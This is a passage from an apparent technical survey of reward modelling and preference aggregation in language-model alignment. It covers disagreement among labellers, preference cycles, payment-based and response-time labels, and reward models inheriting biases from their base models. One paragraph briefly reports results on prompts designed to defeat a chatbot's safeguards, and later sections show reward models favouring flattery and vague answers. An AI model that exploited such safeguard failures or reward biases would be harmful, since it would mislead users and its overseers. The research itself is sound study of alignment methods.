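Answer 2 has the highest mean. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and the other two share the rest equally, training also ranks answer 2 first. If answer 3 makes up 4%, training ranks answer 1 first, even with unlimited data. This is because answer 1 is preferred to answer 3 more often than answer 2 is, so its ranking improves when more comparisons include answer 3.

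They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible replies as options and estimated their rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third reply first, although it was no group's favourite, while the mean reward favoured "not at all likely". Moderately changing how often each reply served as the alternative produced a different Borda winner. The rewards came from an assumed choice model and nobody trained a language model on them, so the example shows that real disagreements can produce this sensitivity, but not how often they do in preference datasets.

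### What an even split can mean

Before deciding how to combine labellers' choices, a developer would want to know whether the labellers really disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50–50 vote fits three different situations. Every labeller may be choosing at random between answers that seem equally good. Half the labellers may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or no labeller may have a preference, but the form may force them to pick an answer.

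Asking the same person the same question twice reveals firm disagreement. In all three situations, two different labellers contradict each other half the time. But if half the labellers firmly prefer each answer, each labeller gives the same answer both times, whereas someone who chooses at random gives a different answer half the time. In general, the rate at which different labellers contradict each other, minus the rate at which labellers contradict themselves, is half the variance, across people, of their average choice (scored +1 for one answer and −1 for the other). This assumes that each person's second choice is independent of the first, so labellers who remember and repeat their earlier choice would make the disagreement look firmer than it is.

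Repeating a question can't show whether a labeller chose at random or was forced to choose without having a preference, but a "no preference" button can. The distinction matters because a developer might average away noise, offer different answers to people who disagree, and ask the user for more information when labellers have no preference. In simulations where all three cases had the same vote shares, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule using only the votes picked the right response about as often as chance. When repeated questions and the option to abstain were added, the rule reliably identified all three cases.

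Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when labellers belong to unidentified groups, one comparison per person cannot reveal the mix of preferences in the population, however many people take part. In their proof, half the users have exactly opposite preferences to the other half, so every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

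Having users choose among three answers can reveal a split in their preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose the answers have formality levels of −1, 0 and 1, and the reward is 3 times the formality for half the users and −3 times the formality for the other half. Shown all three answers, users pick the middle one only 5% of the time, whereas indifferent users would pick it 33% of the time.

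Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and co-authors. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of users, each of whom makes at least one choice among three or more answers, and enough variation in what the developer shows them. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the errors follow the many-answer version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these conditions, the choices determine how common each set of weights is in the population, but not which user has which weights. A developer who wants to personalise answers therefore still needs more data about each person.

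### Whether a more detailed reward model helps

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's loss above the unavoidable minimum into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same. *Agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single score can fit, even after the model has distinguished the answers, and it can increase when the model represents each answer in more detail.

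Their example is the cycle of three answers. A model with only one feature, shared by the first and third answers, must give those two the same score, so it predicts an even split where the true figures are 33% and 67%. A second feature lets the model score all three answers differently, but when the pairs are equally common, the best fit is still a tie. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but the second feature changes it from embedding loss to agreement cost.

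Dong and colleagues measured both parts on synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As they used more features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. They also showed that the region of cyclic preferences grew, but only for the synthetic data. Agreement cost also includes failures without a cycle, like the 74%, 74% and 75% above, so its rise on real data may not mean that cycles became more common.

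Dong and colleagues also report that the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A model can always ignore an extra feature, so adding features cannot raise the loss on the same population if a developer refits the scores as well as possible. The reported rise in loss beyond that intermediate number may therefore come from incomplete fitting. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, they did not refit the language model for each number of features, but kept it fixed and only averaged its implicit rewards over groups of answers. Although their results are a good reason not to expect larger reward models to resolve disagreement, they are a weak reason to prefer smaller ones.

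### One person without a single ranking

One person's choices can also form a cycle, so separating the labellers doesn't guarantee that each has a reward function to recover. Raheja and Pochhi attribute such cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. For example, a labeller might judge answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and pick whichever answer wins on two of the three. If these criteria rank the answers as the three labellers in the earlier cycle did, this labeller's choices will also form a cycle.

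Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people do not have fixed preferences to report, but construct them from reasons and values, often in response to a particular choice. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. The weighing depends on context, so someone whose values have not changed may favour the kinder answer after reading a distressed message and the more exact one after reading guidelines on accuracy. A reward model can take account of the message if it is part of the prompt, but not of guidelines that only the labeller saw.

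Sometimes people cannot weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Suppose the second country now offers slightly higher wages, and the person still cannot choose. A reward function could represent the first dilemma by giving both options the same score, but it could not also represent the second, because the higher wages would raise the score for moving above the score for staying.

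Comparisons would probably not reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or torn between conflicting values. If the form forces a choice, both cases may produce splits near 50%, and a Bradley–Terry model would fit them well. The reward would predict the labels but misrepresent an unresolved conflict between values as indifference. A designer might treat the two cases differently, for instance by letting an assistant pick freely when the user is indifferent but leaving a hard choice about emigration to the user.

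Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. They conclude that a general assistant should instead follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how often labellers construct preferences on the spot or how much the results vary. Rewards can still have practical uses even if their argument is right, because an assistant has to give some answer, and a developer who wants it to follow negotiated standards may still use comparisons to check whether it does.

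### Rare cycles, separate rewards and models without scores

A defender of ordinary reward models can reply that cycles may be rare or weak in practice. Dong and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 proof by Liu and co-authors that cycles become almost certain as the pool of labellers grows. That result depends on assumptions about how preferences vary, and even a certain cycle need not be large or involve answers that matter. Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if there is an odd number of people, all the answers lie on one scale, such as length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal. The loss from a cycle falls quickly as the cycle weakens, from 0.057 per comparison when each answer beats the next 67% of the time to 0.005 when it does so 55% of the time.

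A small loss in the reward model can still noticeably affect the language model. With 55% majorities and the same uneven mix of pairs as before, training at $\beta = 0.1$ makes A more than eight times as likely as C, although labellers slightly prefer C. Even if cycles were rare, the Borda problem would remain, because it can arise with only two answers and two groups.

Another reply is to estimate a reward for each person or group and then combine the rewards by an explicit rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop such rules for people whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. For example, a developer could maximise the average reward while limiting how much any group loses. In the 30/70 example, knowing the two groups' rewards would let the developer choose A on purpose, or choose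 B and acknowledge the loss to the minority.

Each group's reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt, which restricts these rules. If a rule chooses the answer whose worst-off group does best, its choice can depend on those constants. Suppose one group's rewards are 2 for answer A and 0 for answer B, while another group's are 0 for A and 1 for B. Adding 5 to both of the first group's rewards makes the rule choose B, and adding 5 to both of the second group's makes it choose A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a rule that scores each answer only by the groups' rewards for it must be a weighted sum to avoid this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues instead use the largest regret of any group, in which the constants cancel because they raise a group's actual and best outcomes equally. Unknown differences in scale between groups still affect both averages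 and regrets.

Shirali and colleagues show that linking even two labels from the same person allows a partial correction towards the mean reward. They also give a training loss that learns the best model exactly without separate reward models, but it can use only the comparisons on which every type of labeller agrees, and they prove that no such loss can use the others. Using all the data requires individual reward models, which take extra computation to train and extra storage.

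Siththaranjan and colleagues use one model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer. In a 2023 experiment, now mainly of historical interest, they combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness without marking which was which. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version that predicted a range and scored each answer by the low end did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range is a sign that labels conflict, but using the low end as the score still involves choosing whose labels should count.

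Developers can also give up scores and directly model the probability that one answer beats another. Such a model can represent a cycle exactly. Raheja and Pochhi describe *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a language model whose answers people would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. For the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against any single answer, this mixture is equally likely to have a 67%, 33% or 50% chance of winning, so it wins half the time overall. The result does not depend on which pairs were common in the data, as long as each pair was compared often enough to estimate its probability. Voting theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests adapting it and related voting rules to direct preference optimisation.

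This works for cycles but not for strong minorities. In the 30/70 example, B wins 51.7% of comparisons, so without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the Nash solution always gives B.

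## Whether choice frequencies measure how much people care

When 80% of labellers prefer one answer to another, standard training gives it a reward lead of 1.386. On the harmless view, this lead measures how much better the answer is. If behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes, the lead may reflect only how easily labellers can see which answer is better. The difference matters for the trained model because training favours an answer more strongly when its lead is larger.

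### What a frequency has to show

To infer a difference in reward from how often labellers choose one answer over another, a developer has to assume that they pick the better answer more often when the difference is larger. The developer must also assume that this relationship follows the logistic curve and is the same for every pair of answers, whether they concern poetry or medicine.

There is good evidence for the first assumption. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls it one of the most robust facts in psychology that people judge which of two lights is brighter more accurately when the lights differ more. Researchers have found the same pattern in choices between colours and between gambles. But *Time Will Tell* also stresses that an analyst can't infer anything about preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. Suppose someone finds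 A better than B by 1 on 80% of days and worse by 9 on the other 20%. They choose A 80% of the time, although on average they find it worse by 1.

The estimated strength of a preference also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose labellers choose one improvement 75% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Under the logistic curve, the second is worth 6.3 times as much as the first. If the labellers' errors follow a normal distribution instead, it is worth 4.6 times as much. The two curves are hard to tell apart for moderate majorities, so most of the data would not show which ratio is right.

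Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of answers, so there is often no choice frequency to measure. For one isolated pair, the training loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead in score grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. As *ResponseRank* explains, leads stay finite largely because neural networks tend to give similar answers similar scores.

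Suppose labellers compare a polite answer with a curt one on each of 100 prompts, and choose the polite answer 80 times. A network that treats all the pairs alike gives politeness a reward lead of about 1.39. But suppose the labellers chose the polite answer on all 50 formal prompts and on 30 of the 50 casual ones. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt gives politeness a very large lead on formal prompts and a lead of about 0.41 on casual ones. The inferred strength of the preference therefore depends on which pairs the network groups together, as well as on the labellers.

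This grouping can still recover real information. In one *ResponseRank* simulation, the labellers never made a mistake, so there were no error frequencies. A Bradley–Terry model still learned gaps whose sizes had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true sizes. But the simulated rewards were smooth functions of the items' features, which made them easy for a network to generalise. The harm an answer does need not vary as smoothly with its wording, since changing one digit in a dose can make good advice dangerous.

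### The spelling slip and the medical error

Whitfill and Slocum use two pairs of answers as a counterexample to the idea that choice frequencies measure importance. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Labellers would reject the worse answer almost every time in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

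More labels would help little, because frequencies near 100% are hard to measure. Rejection rates of 99% and 99.9% correspond to leads of 4.6 and 6.9, and distinguishing them would take hundreds of labels on the same pair. The example also shows that one curve cannot fit both pairs if rewards represent importance. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with an improvement worth 100 on a medical prompt and improvements worth 0.2 on two others. With a choice sharpness of 1, only 55% of labellers would choose an improvement worth 0.2, but nearly everyone notices a spelling mistake.

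A defender of the harmless view can reply that the trained model should avoid both mistakes anyway. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives both answers equally often, a lead of 4.6 already makes the better answer practically certain, so the exact size of the lead doesn't matter. The size does matter with a much stronger penalty, $\beta = 2$, because the ideal model would still give the dangerous advice 9% of the time.

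But the ideal solution assumes that a model can improve its answers to every prompt independently. A real network has limited parameters and training steps, so improving one answer can make another worse. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model makes the medical improvement and another makes the two small ones. The second model wins by two comparisons to one, even though its improvements are worth a total of 0.4 and the medical improvement is worth 100.

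Their Theorem 4.1 shows more generally that no algorithm that learns only which answer in each pair is better can select the most preferred available model for every possible preference and set of available models. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, where each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would produce the same labels, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

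The theorem assumes error-free labels, so it does not refute the harmless view, which holds that the size of each preference can be inferred from Bradley–Terry errors. The spelling example is the more serious challenge because it gives reason to doubt that the frequency of errors depends on the stakes at all.

Whitfill and Slocum agree that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't matter for choosing a model. The dispute is about scale. They prove that a reward can rank all models correctly only if its scale is the same for every prompt.

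To test whether training trades prompts against each other, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is consistent with trade-offs, but noisy labels could also produce it. In a separate check, their labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. If each labeller is equally likely to pick the majority's choice in every pair, about 21% of labels go against the majority. A model that learned the majority's preferences perfectly would end with a higher loss on those examples.

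### Asking labellers what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting the missing information directly. They asked labellers to choose the better answer and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. The labellers reported that stating an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing.

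Two randomly drawn examples suggest that the amounts were meaningful. A labeller gave a high value, 6.34, to a proper answer about data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. A pair of accurate answers about the nuclear family, one more formal and informative than the other, got 0.13.

Training then fits the payment $w$ for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$ by minimising

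$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2 .$$

The DPO version replaces $r$ with the implicit reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method selects the most preferred model, given payments for every pair on every prompt. They assume that payments measure value exactly and that an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each.

They present two findings as evidence against Bradley–Terry. One is that the payments, pooled across pairs, have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This does not test the model, because in the derivation that Dong and colleagues use, the logistic distribution describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair. It does not restrict how true reward differences vary from pair to pair, so a dataset could contain mostly small differences and still fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

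The model trained on payments also predicted the stated payments on held-out pairs with 55.92% less squared error than the model trained on choices. The payments therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, but that pattern may not be importance, because the test used the same kind of judgement as the training. If the labellers had habitually offered more for longer answers, the payment-trained model would have learned that habit and still predicted their payments well.

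Part of the improvement may also come from the error measure. Training on squared error shrinks uncertain predictions, which DPO's loss does not do in the same way. If both models' leads correlated at 0.3 with the payments, and DPO's leads varied as widely as the payments do, scaling down the other model's leads to minimize squared error would make its error 35% lower than DPO's, although it would be no better at telling large payments from small ones.

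The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments usually do not differ greatly, but that research concerned other goods. They also pooled two procedures, one in which labellers valued improvements in money and one in which they valued them relative to a reference improvement set to 1. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, so these data cannot show whether different people would pay similar amounts for the same improvement.

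A smaller experiment provides more direct evidence, because it compared the methods with labellers' choices between whole models. The two models in each case differed on only three prompts. Labellers judged the answers to each prompt, stated payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, and DPO 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments favoured it 92% of the time, and DPO 33%.

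This supports the claim that single labels leave out something labellers care about. It doesn't show that frequencies would leave it out too, because DPO had no repeated choices to learn from. The labellers may also have kept their overall choice consistent with the payments they had just stated. Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results.

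They also trained Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, so the next results are mainly of historical interest. In a simulation where a reward model supplied the true values, training on exact reward differences produced about 50% more reward than training on choices. With the real payments, the results were more modest:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
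| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The theory predicts this pattern. Training on payments barely changed how often the model was right overall, but the model was right more often where more was at stake and less often on style. Claude's importance ratings matter most because they are independent of the payments. However, Whitfill and Slocum give no error margins for these figures, and the advantage depends heavily on $\beta$. On the first measure, the advantage was 15 percentage points at $\beta = 0.01$ and zero at $\beta = 0.25$.

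### Inferring strength from time and agreement

A labeller's response time can also indicate how strong a preference is, without the labeller stating an amount, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) model this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* using the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account from psychology. In this model, a labeller accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better answer at a rate $v$ equal to the reward difference. The labeller decides when the evidence reaches a threshold $h$ in either direction. The probability of choosing the better answer is $\sigma(2hv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice sharpness of $2h$.

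Choices alone therefore cannot separate $h$ from $v$. A careful labeller with $h = 1$ and a reward difference of 1 and a hasty labeller with $h = 0.5$ and a difference of 2 are both right 88% of the time. However, the model predicts an average decision time of $(h/v)\tanh(hv)$, which is 0.76 for the careful labeller and 0.19 for the hasty one, so decision times can separate how strong a preference is from how carefully the labeller chose. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together recover the population's average preference, even if each anonymous labeller answers only once, provided that everyone uses the same threshold.

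Their test on real data used 13,793 choices between money now and $10 later. The method estimated the average relative weight that 98 people gave to amount and delay slightly more accurately than a pooled Bradley–Terry model did. But they calculated the target average by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so the test could not show whether that model measures strength of preference correctly.

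Alós-Ferrer and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from weaker assumptions, requiring only that people choose faster when the momentary difference between the options is larger. If the person in the example usually likes A slightly but sometimes dislikes it strongly, their rare choices of B would be quick. If those choices are slow, an analyst can rule out this explanation and conclude that the person prefers A on average.

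*ResponseRank* avoids assuming a precise link between time and strength. It sorts comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as all those by one labeller, and uses only their order. For a group of two, where $s_1$ is the reward lead in the faster comparison and $s_2$ the lead in the slower one, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

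The first factor rewards the model for making the faster comparison's lead positive and larger than the slower comparison's lead. The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the slower comparison. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to standard training.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. With all the data, the correlation between learned and true gap sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56 when the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, and from 0.53 to 0.68 in a less noisy simulation. Scrambling the times lowered the correlation to below 0.3, so the gains came from the times.

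Response times from real labellers were much less useful in experiments on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judgements of each pair. Ranking comparisons by response time performed poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included rating the strength of each preference and writing justifications. Ranking by stated strength, slight or clear, improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Ranking by how many of the four workers agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

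Agreement among workers is a choice frequency, so this last result gives the harmless view some support. But the benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, not whether its leads are the right size. Agreement could help the model pick correctly just by identifying reliable labels. Agreement also cannot distinguish the spelling slip from the medical error, because all four workers would probably agree on both.

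Response time could even put those two in the wrong order, because a labeller may see a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to recognise a dangerous dose. *ResponseRank* could compare medical prompts only with one another, but then it would not learn directly how much they matter relative to spelling. Like standard training, the method also leaves an added constant undetermined and gives no firm basis for comparing the scores of poems with those of code if labellers never compared the two.

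Graded labels could separate the two mistakes, since a labeller can call one answer slightly better and another much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls earlier ways of using such labels ad hoc, and instead models how people choose among the grades. Its reward models predicted about 85% of held-out grades to within one level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels of good, normal and bad to give scores an absolute meaning, so a misspelt answer could count as normal and the dangerous one as bad. Neither kind of grade measures how many small improvements a large one is worth.

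### What would settle the dispute

Testing the curve requires repeated choices from the same people as well as from different ones, because pooling people who disagree also distorts frequencies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call for datasets that repeat items across sessions. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, but the person may instead have no preference or be responding to the order of the answers. In two existing datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

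Their review also gives a reason not to treat stated payments as the final standard. In experiments dating back to 1971, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher value when asked to put a number on each. If stated payments and choices rank importance differently, an experimenter needs a third measure to decide between them.

Choices with real consequences could provide a measure of how much labellers care. An experimenter could have labellers choose between a model that certainly fixes the spelling mistake and one that fixes the medical error with a small probability, and then have them rely on the model they get. A labeller who is indifferent when that probability is 0.2% values the medical fix 500 times as much as the spelling fix. The experimenter could also ask labellers how much they would pay for each fix and deduct that amount from their wages. Either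 measure would have to cover many kinds of prompt and include pairs of responses on which labellers are divided, because choice frequencies are most informative for those pairs.

If the log-odds of repeated choices rose in proportion to these measures, at the same rate for every kind of prompt, the harmless view would be right about scale. If the rate differed between areas such as medicine and style, developers could correct for it using a modest number of payments or gambles in each area. If pairs with the same choice frequency differed widely in value even within one area, this correction would fail, and developers would have to collect judgements of importance for individual comparisons or set the priorities themselves.

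## What decides the reward where the comparisons are silent

Payments and gambles could show how much better one answer is than another, but only for answers that somebody judged. Rewards that fit the comparisons equally well can lead to different models when developers apply them to answers, users and tools that no labeller saw, as they do in practice. The argument that differences between these rewards are harmless assumes that the comparisons cover everything the trained model might write.

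### When an action has new consequences

Suppose an assistant can send a request to a booking tool, which returns a refundable ticket half the time and a non-refundable one otherwise. Labellers judge the request before anyone knows the outcome, and their choices imply that it is worth 1. A reward of 1 for either ticket fits these choices. So does a reward of 3 for the refundable ticket and −1 for the other, because the average is the same. If the airline then stops selling refundable tickets, the request is still worth 1 under the first pair of rewards but −1 under the second. If doing nothing is worth 0, the assistant should now send the request only under the first pair.

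This is the same redistribution over next states that noisy policies leave open. By Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, a reward that fits the old data can give the request any value $L$ once the probabilities change. With $r_1$ for the refundable ticket and $r_2$ for the other, the two requirements are

$$0.5\,r_1 + 0.5\,r_2 = 1, \qquad r_2 = L .$$

Setting $L = -1$ gives rewards of 3 and −1, and $L = 50$ gives −48 and 50. A solution always exists, because two different sets of probabilities give two independent equations.

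Even a tiny change in the probabilities is enough, but only if the rewards are extreme. If the share of non-refundable tickets rises from 50% to 51%, an average of −1 requires a reward of 101 for refundable tickets and −99 for non-refundable ones. A developer who knows that every ticket is worth between −5 and 5 can rule these out, which leaves the new average between 0.92 and 1.08. The theorem is therefore most worrying when the consequences of an action change a lot.

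This ambiguity arises when a message goes to a user who may reply in different ways, or to a tool that may return different results. It does not arise within a single answer, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, the longer text, so there is no average over outcomes. Labellers can remove much of the ambiguity by comparing complete records that include the outcome, because their choices then show what each kind of ticket is worth. These comparisons still provide no information about a kind of ticket that the tool never returned during data collection.

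A developer could instead remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the request, but this may be false. If the true rewards are 3 and −1, a fixed reward of 1 for the request is wrong once refundable tickets are gone. Skalse and colleagues also point out that when the new environment contains states very different from those in the old one, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. Reward models for language face a similar problem even without users or tools, because nobody compared most of the possible answers.

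### How the starting point fills the gaps

The vocabularies of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, two popular families of open models, share about 85,500 tokens, enough for more than seven billion two-token answers to each prompt. Unified Feedback, a public collection of comparisons used in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), has only about 850,000 pairs across all its prompts. A reward model still scores every answer, usually by computing features of the answer and adding them up with learned weights.

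Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, accuracy $f_1$ and warmth $f_2$, as $w_1f_1 + w_2f_2$. If the two answers in every training pair are equally warm, the warmth terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, and ordinary training never changes $w_2$. A reward model that starts with $w_2 = 0.5$ and another that starts with $w_2 = -0.5$ can therefore fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose also that two equally accurate answers differ in warmth by 1, and the reference model gives them equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, a language model trained on the first reward model gives the warmer answer 99.3% of the time, and one trained on the second gives it 0.7% of the time.

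Comparisons between answers that differ in warmth would determine $w_2$. If labellers chose the warmer answer 60% of the time, both reward models would end up with $w_2 = 0.41$, given enough training. In a real reward model, the features come from the base model, the language model from which training starts, and they change during training. The base model can therefore also affect which answers the reward model treats as similar.

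The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits the damage, but how much depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times. If a developer collects 100,000 pairs of the model's answers, the chance that this kind appears at all is only 18%. If the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above the usual answer, the ideal trained model gives it about seven times in a million at $\beta = 1$, but 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model would select it at most 16 times in a million, because it only chooses among 16 answers from the reference model.

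### "Love" and "Freedom"

Christian and colleagues looked for traces of the base model in ten leading open reward models, four built from Gemma 2 and six from versions of Llama 3. The reward models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts with slightly different wording, half asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and half for the worst. A dictionary validated by psychologists supplied two groups of words. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

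For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a random result from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

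The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring words, which matter most when a developer trains a language model to maximise the score. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only relative to Gemma-based ones.

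These ten models also differ in size and training data. To see whether the base models were responsible, Christian and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before any reward-model training. They found the same pattern in the probabilities the two models gave to 82 nouns, even in the versions that had only learned to predict text. They also used the formula behind DPO to turn the difference between two language models into an implicit reward, weighted towards words that the models use. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the reward for moving from Gemma to Llama. This is not separate evidence, because an implicit reward is only another way of expressing the models' probabilities.

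To test the influence of the base model more directly, they trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the same comparisons, with the same settings and the standard Bradley–Terry loss. With Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining.

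More comparisons reduced the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, it took about 100,000 to mitigate the gap, and Christian and colleagues conclude that enough preference data may overcome some inherited biases. But reward models built from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it persisted at the largest number of comparisons.

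Another pair of reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the other researchers who trained them had added a term to the loss to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and that term may have preserved the bias too.

One-word answers are unusual, and all these base models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about which values today's reward models favour. They do show that identical comparisons can produce different rewards, and that the difference can depend on the base model.

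### Inherited tastes and exaggerated patterns

The same influence appears with answers of ordinary length. In *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from close relatives of it, higher than other reward models did. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality between the eight language models cannot explain this. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it held among reward models trained on the same data. Training on comparisons that included answers from Tulu, an open family of models, also raised the ranks of Tulu's answers.

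Training can also remove differences between base models. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to otherwise identical answers. They used older models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Before preference training, each base model had its own pattern. Flan-T5 favoured "white" over "hispanic", for example, while Falcon did the opposite. After training on Reddit votes, the reward models had similar patterns, consistently favouring "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial labels. After training on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers, an answer with no gender statement usually scored highest instead.

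The Reddit datasets had about 10,000 comparisons each, far fewer than the 100,000 in the experiment on love and freedom. But people on Reddit often describe themselves, so the votes may provide indirect information about self-descriptions. The number of comparisons may matter less than whether they are relevant to the feature in question.

Reward models can converge and still be wrong. On questions about legal advice, a reward model built from Llama 2 scored an answer beginning "I am a woman." above the same answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

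Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The four reward models, two built from Gemma and two from Llama, were all trained on the Skywork comparisons. On average across models and features, their rankings differed from the majority human judgment 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

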